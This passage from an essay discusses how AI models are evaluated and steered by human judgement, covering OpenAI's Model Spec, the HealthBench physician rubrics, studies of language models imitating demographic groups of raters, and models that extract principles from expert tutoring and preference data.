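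OpenAI doesn't expect more capable models to make its Model Spec unnecessary, because intelligence alone can't determine how to trade one value against another. It also doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters. The Model Spec therefore includes short examples of hard borderline cases, usually with one answer that complies and one that doesn't. These examples work much like preference data, except that OpenAI's staff choose the better answer and anyone can read the examples.

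Neither document reveals how much judging human raters still do. The Model Spec deliberately omits the details of training. Lambert reports that many teams new to this work use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human data from scratch. People also write the requests used in training and work on tasks that are difficult for the best models. A narrow group could still influence a model by writing those requests, which determine the topics it is trained on.

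### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, often with a number of points for each. Suppose a parent writes that their four-month-old baby has a temperature of 39°C, has been vomiting and has had only one wet nappy today. The parent asks how much ibuprofen to give. A doctor writes five criteria, and an AI grader decides which of them two answers meet:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
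| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists warning signs that need emergency care | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises speaking to a doctor today | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises against ibuprofen at this age unless a doctor recommends it | +6 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a dose without knowing the baby's weight | −7 | No | Yes |
| Total, out of a possible 25 | | 19 (76%) | 18 (72%) |

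The first answer wins narrowly. If the doctor had given eight points instead of six for the advice about ibuprofen, the first answer would score 19 out of 27 (70%) and the second 20 out of 27 (74%). The choice of weights can therefore change which answer scores higher, and doctors may find weights as hard to choose as MYCIN's certainty factors. The criteria also depend on where a doctor works. British guidance allows ibuprofen from three months for babies above a certain weight, while American doctors usually advise waiting until six months unless a doctor recommends it.

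The rubric's largest omission is dehydration. Vomiting and dry nappies suggest that the baby may be dehydrated, in which case ibuprofen could harm the kidneys. An answer that warned of this would earn no credit for it. A doctor comparing two complete answers might notice the warning and prefer that answer, even if she hadn't thought of dehydration when she wrote the rubric.

Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on a large scale in *HealthBench* (2025), which tests how well chatbots answer health questions. 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one, and the score is the answer's total divided by the most points it could earn.

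The researchers checked the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. It scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. It did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas, which means physicians also often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. The grader therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for a physician when the criterion already exists. These results don't show that the physicians chose the right criteria, or that the grader would detect something they had left out.

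HealthBench avoids some of the problems of expert systems. Its physicians wrote criteria for particular conversations, so they didn't need rules to cover every baby with a fever. A language model can also apply a criterion such as "uses plain language", which MYCIN could not do. But a criterion that no physician thought to write still goes unscored, just as a rule that no expert mentioned never entered a rule base. The physicians came from 60 countries, but that is only about four or five per country on average, and they can't speak for patients about which advice is easy to follow. These limits matter less for checking a drug's dose than for deciding how to tell someone that they are dying.

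Rubrics written by ordinary people also seem to miss a lot. In Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up study, the public's criteria predicted a rater's preference only a little over 60% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from differences between people, and some may come from qualities that nobody wrote down. A developer could look for missing criteria by having doctors choose between answers without seeing the rubric. Whenever several doctors preferred the answer with the lower rubric score, the developer could ask them what the rubric had missed.

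### Models that answer as members of a group

A developer that can't recruit enough people from some group might have a model imitate them instead. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They used 7,210 English texts that 971 people had already rated on a five-point scale: workplace emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. They compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings from each group, using the same measure of match that Santurkar and colleagues applied to opinion polls.

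The models matched White and college-educated people best when they were given no description of a rater, so a model with no assigned identity is not a neutral stand-in for the public. Most models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, matched White raters better than Black raters. The average gap was 0.047, or about a fifth of a step on a five-point scale. There was almost no gap between men and women.

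The researchers then told the models to answer as, for example, a Black woman or a man with a college degree. For models that had only learned to predict text, this improved the match with every group on average. For instruction-following models, the average effect was close to zero. The description improved the match for White people, men, and people with a college degree or no more than a high-school education, but worsened it for Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees.

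The damage was greatest for offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The table shows how each group's average rating for offensiveness differed from the overall human average, on a scale from zero to one, and how far the description moved the instruction-following models:

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
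| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, but models told to answer as women rated them as more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions led the models to follow a stereotype of who takes offence. This exaggeration can't fully explain why the models moved further from Black raters' scores. If the models had started at the human average, which was 0.052 below Black raters, a rise of 0.080 would have brought them closer, to 0.028 above. They probably started too high, so any rise took them further away.

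Describing a group to a model can bring its politeness ratings closer to people's for the wrong reason. The models initially rated emails as much less polite than people did, and most descriptions raised their ratings, which improved the match. But only five of the 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. Asian raters, for example, found the emails less polite than average, but the description made the models rate the emails as more polite.

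These results cover three tasks in English and models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models might do better. But among the models tested, size made no difference to the effect of a description. Each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for any one text are rough. The researchers partly allowed for this by also checking how often the model's most likely rating was the group's most common one.

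The uneven effect seems to come from instruction training, since it didn't appear in the models before that training. Such training often includes human preference data, although this study can't show whether raters caused the effect. If they did, replacing raters with a model would hide their influence without removing it. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using these descriptions instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned. Their finding is also a reason to be cautious about Brodkey and colleagues' test of chatbot answers, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people.

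### Models that explain what experts do

Models may be more useful for describing judgements that people have already made. An expert may be unable to explain a decision, but a model that reads hundreds of them might find a pattern and put it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring.

The researchers used conversations in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each came with a reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and listed steps that expert teachers seem to follow. The researchers then compared this list with a three-step framework from earlier interviews with four expert tutors.

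In the more informative of their two experiments, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths received one of these guides, another guide or none, and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of experts replying to the same mistakes:

| Guidance | Points below experts |
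| --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's list, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's list, written from the conversations | −0.09 |

The guide based on experts' behaviour closed the gap, and did significantly better than the one based on what experts said in interviews. But about four-fifths of that advantage came from how caring the replies sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

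The layout of the guides may explain much of this. GPT-4o's guide was a list of eight steps that began with acknowledging the student's effort and ended with encouragement. The experts' framework also mentioned encouragement, but as one of many strategies to choose from. The experts could evidently say that encouragement mattered, so this part of their knowledge wasn't tacit. A clearer version of their framework might have worked just as well.

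The other experiment supports this suspicion. GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and its overall scores didn't differ significantly whether it used the list based on conversations or general tips from a university's tutoring website. The list did make its replies more useful than the tips did, by 0.40 points, so GPT-4o had probably learned something specific about teaching maths. The list also helped GPT-4o's replies score 0.675 points higher than the experts' own. That might be because a consistent rule can outperform the person it came from, as Goldberg's formulas did, or because the grader rewards more explicit praise than experts think a child needs.

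Cho and colleagues had eight people with tutoring experience score some of the replies. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether children learned more, which would be the best test of whether the guide had captured good teaching. The results suggest that models can turn examples of expert work into practical advice, but they are only weak evidence that models can explain what experts can't put into words.

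*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to preference data. As Coyne notes, this reverses the usual order by having a model extract principles from people's judgements. The model reads pairs of answers and suggests principles that would explain which one the rater chose. The method groups similar suggestions, tests how well a model following each principle reproduces the raters' choices, and keeps the most successful. A developer could use these principles to check whether its raters reward length or flattery, or run the method separately on different groups of raters to see where they disagree.

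Several sets of principles can fit the same choices, though. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of condolence notes and always choose the one that is both shorter and more specific about the person who died. The principles "choose the shorter note" and "choose the more specific note" would each reproduce all 100 choices. But a chatbot trained on the first might write two curt lines, while one trained on the second might write a page of memories.

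The developer could show raters both principles and ask which one they had followed, but their answers might be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that an item's position had affected their choice when it had. Having the raters choose between a long, specific note and a short, vague one would be a better test, because the two principles favour different notes.
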